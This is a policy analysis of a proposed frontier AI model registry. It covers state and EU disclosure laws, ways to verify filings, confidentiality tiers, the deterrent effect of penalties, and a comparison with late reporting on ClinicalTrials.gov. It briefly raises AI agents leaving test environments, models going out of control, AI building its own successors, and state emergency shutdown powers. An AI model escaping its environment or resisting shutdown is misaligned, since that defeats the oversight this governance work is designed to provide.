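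The agencies responded in November by recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also recommended that the state be allowed to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CSIS had found that shutdown requirements had lost support, but its analysis ran only to June.

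None of this is law yet. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028 unless two thirds of legislators agreed to treat it as urgent. One of the four outside advisers was Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote both research proposals for a model registry. The governor's summary doesn't mention a model register, though another law, AB 1405, will create a register for AI auditors.

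*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report published that month, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence so that lawmakers don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. That is a fair test of the law's first year. The law did badly on incidents, because it didn't require OpenAI to report the event that did so much to change California's policy. It did better on public documents. The Future of Life Institute found that companies' safety frameworks became more complete as legal deadlines approached.

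The Carnegie report recommends that California make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies early choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies to cover, how much detail frameworks need, and how officials sort incident reports. Sorting matters more if California widens the definition of an incident. A rule that covered every time an agent left its test environment could produce dozens of reports a year, and officials would need to know which ones to read first.

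### Who reads and checks the entries

Reading the filings is manageable. If 15 developers each filed eight times a year and an official spent two working days on each filing, the work would take 240 days, slightly more than one person can do in a year. That official would have no time left for incidents, and checking the filings against other information would take much longer. New York's office hired its first full-time employee only in September. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff by 2025, but it works on the whole AI Act and also supports European AI companies.

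Governments and companies also recruit from the same small group of specialists. According to the notes to *Trust but Verify*, one of the report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Officials can check entries in four main ways.

| Check | Most useful for | Main weakness | Where it exists |
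|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Test methods, security levels, oversight of internal use | Companies usually choose and pay the auditor | Required in Illinois, optional in California and New York |
| Cloud and chip records | Training compute | Rough figures, and no outside supplier if the developer owns the machines | No scheme requires them for this purpose |
| Inspections and direct testing | Any field that officials doubt | Needs legal powers and skilled staff | The EU can demand access to a model |
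| Whistleblowers | Facts the company left out | Staff may not know what the company filed | California protects some employees |

State legislators have repeatedly dropped mandatory audits from their bills. CSIS reports that New York's bill originally required outside evaluation but no longer did when the governor signed it. California legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. The two California audit laws signed in 2026 don't require developers to hire auditors either. According to Moses, the criteria for certifying auditors under SB 813 are due by May 1, 2027, and the register of auditors under AB 1405 starts in 2029.

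The delay has some justification. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about auditors' work and its pitfalls. If a state required audits before setting standards for them, a developer could meet the requirement by hiring the least demanding auditor.

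Cloud records are cheaper to use but less precise, because a cloud company's bill shows chip-hours but not utilisation. For the hypothetical model, the bill would show that a claim of 10^25 operations was false, but not whether the run exceeded the American threshold of 10^26. The cloud company also might not be neutral, since Amazon and Google both supply computing to Anthropic and own large stakes in it.

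The lapsed Commerce draft was backed by stronger inspection powers than any of the state laws. The department issued it under the Defense Production Act, which authorises the president to inspect books, records and premises and to take sworn testimony. Officials who doubted an entry could have questioned under oath the engineer who wrote it. Even rare inspections would give companies a reason to be careful. If officials picked three of 15 developers at random each year, each developer would have a 20% chance of inspection in any year and a 67% chance of at least one inspection over five years.

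Whistleblowers cost the government almost nothing and can reveal things that auditors didn't think to ask about. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who builds training clusters would know if the company had understated its compute, but probably isn't covered. New York's law has no whistleblower protections at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

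Confidentiality further weakens this check, because employees can't spot a false entry they never see. A registry could require the developer to show each filing to the staff whose work it describes before submitting it.

### Public and confidential tiers

The Commerce draft would have kept everything confidential, while California and New York split the material between public documents and confidential reports. A model registry would work best with three tiers of information, with the third kept out of government files.

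| Tier | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Names of developers and released models, versions, release and filing dates, whether the weights are public | Anyone |
| Confidential | Compute, detailed test scores, security level, internal uses, plans for unreleased models | Named officials |
| Held by the developer | Test transcripts, training data, security plans, data centre addresses | Officials, on request |

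Some items should move from one tier to another. A model's name is confidential while the developer is training the model and public once customers can use it. A test result could become public after the developer fixes the weakness it revealed. Without rules like these, officials will tend to keep items secret indefinitely, because nobody blames them for withholding something harmless.

The public tier helps keep the registry accurate as well as open. Customers can tell officials if a version on sale is missing from the list, and researchers can compare filing dates with release dates to see which developers filed late. Publishing the filing dates after release gives competitors nothing they could use.

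The confidential tier would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, but it would be small. If 15 developers each had four models and each entry ran to 20 pages, the registry would come to 1,200 pages. An agency could store that on a few computers with no network connection and have officials read it in a secure room. This would be inconvenient if staff consulted the registry every hour, but a registry this small would get only a few filings a week. Sharing reports with other states would increase the risk of theft, so the shared copy should contain only what those states need.

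### Penalties and the gain from hiding something

Even the larger fines under state law are small next to the revenue of the companies they cover.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, no disclosure statement for a year | $365,000 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
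| New York, first violation of other duties | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| EU, general-purpose model duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |

A fine of $1,000 a day should be enough to make a company file the disclosure statement, which is cheap to prepare and contains no secrets. The fine should be compared with the cost of filing rather than with the company's revenue. A company might need 20 hours to list its addresses, owners and contacts, which at $200 an hour costs $4,000, the same as four days of fines. The state's public list of filers will also let anyone see which well-known developers are missing.

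Section 1428 sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day the developer "fails to correct false information". If the count starts only when the office points out the error, a developer could leave a false entry in place for a year, correct it when asked and owe nothing under that provision. The attorney general could seek the larger fines for some false statements, but the office should still say that the daily penalty runs from the day of the false filing.

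For more valuable secrets, a fine deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by hiding a bad test result until after a launch, with a 20% chance of being caught. New York's largest fine would have an expected cost of $600,000. A fine would have to reach $250 million to remove the profit, and the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would allow that for companies with turnover above about $8.3 billion.

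Companies have other reasons to be honest, such as the anger of customers and staff if the truth comes out. Personal liability can matter more than a corporate fine. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully refuses to supply required information can face up to a year in prison.

### Late results on ClinicalTrials.gov

The US register of medical trials shows that many sponsors report late or not at all when the government has large penalties but doesn't use them. Federal law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year after researchers finish collecting the main data. Writing in the *Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials with results due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials, or 41%. By the end of the study, 36% of the trials still had no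 results.

The Food and Drug Administration could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, over ten times New York's rate. It had fined nobody by the time the study appeared, and it didn't send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021. Compliance had stopped improving by July 2018, a few months into the period.

Sponsors that ran many trials reported on time much more often than those that ran few, and drug companies did so more often than universities. This suggests that many sponsors were late because they lacked staff and routines for reporting, not because they had something to hide. A frontier registry would mostly deal with large companies that have compliance departments, and an official could phone all 15 in a day. For filings due on fixed dates, its on-time rate should be well above 41%.

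Event triggers are harder for outsiders to check than fixed deadlines. The due date of a trial's results follows from a date already in the register, so DeVito and colleagues could identify late results with a computer program. Nobody outside a developer can write a similar program to detect a "material change" to a model. Sponsors missed many deadlines that anyone could calculate, so officials should expect developers to miss more of the deadlines that depend on their own judgment, unless the registry also has scheduled confirmations and occasional inspections.

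Because ClinicalTrials.gov is public, outsiders could measure compliance in this study while the regulator was doing little about violations. They could not have done so with a wholly confidential registry, which is another reason to publish filing dates.

### Whether to ask for less or more

Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly rules from states such as California and New York will derail American progress in AI and let a few legislatures impose their will on the whole country. Many of the laws they object to have nothing to do with registries, and the cost of frontier reporting is too small to derail progress, even at the pessimistic estimate of 0.4% of the cost of one training run. Their objection to a few states governing everyone is stronger, but it supports creating a federal registry as much as it supports having no registry.

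A better argument against registries is that the entries contain little that officials don't already have. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. If so, developers will copy text from their system cards, officials will file it, and no decision will change. Writing the entries would also take time from the staff who should be testing models for dangerous abilities, since they are the ones who can describe those abilities. And a developer that wants to hide something will write an entry that looks like everyone else's.

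This is a sound objection to fields that repeat published documents, but not to fields for facts that companies often don't publish, such as training compute, who holds copies of the weights, and what an unreleased model is used for inside the company. Even AEI, a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

Supporters of stronger rules think the current laws are much too weak. ARI argues that, without a verification mechanism, enforcement of SB 53 depends on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Moses goes further and argues that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information, including cases of models going out of control. On this view, officials may become less vigilant once a registry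 gives them a file on every developer, even though the statements in it are unverified.

The Hugging Face case supports independent checks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will commit to third-party monitoring, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Their support weakens the claim that such checks are unworkable. It doesn't show that the cost would be low for everyone, because large developers can afford outside monitors more easily than their smaller competitors can.

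Collecting more information and checking it both take time from the same few officials. With one or two staff, New York would learn more by verifying the compute and test results of three developers than by adding ten fields to every developer's form. The office could also settle part of the dispute over reporting by publishing a yearly list of the fields officials had used in a decision, without naming the company or the case. It would have to remove any field that nobody had used for three years, unless it could explain what emergency the field was for.
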